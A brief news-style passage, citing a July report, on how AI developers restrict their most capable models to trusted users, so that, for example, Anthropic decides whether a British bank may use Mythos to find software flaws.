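Developers have some influence over how safe banks are. According to the July report, developers release some of the most capable models only to users they trust, who can then find and repair flaws before criminals do. Banks outside this group have to wait for access. The Bank of England can order a British bank to repair its software faster, but Anthropic decides whether that bank may use Mythos to find the flaws.
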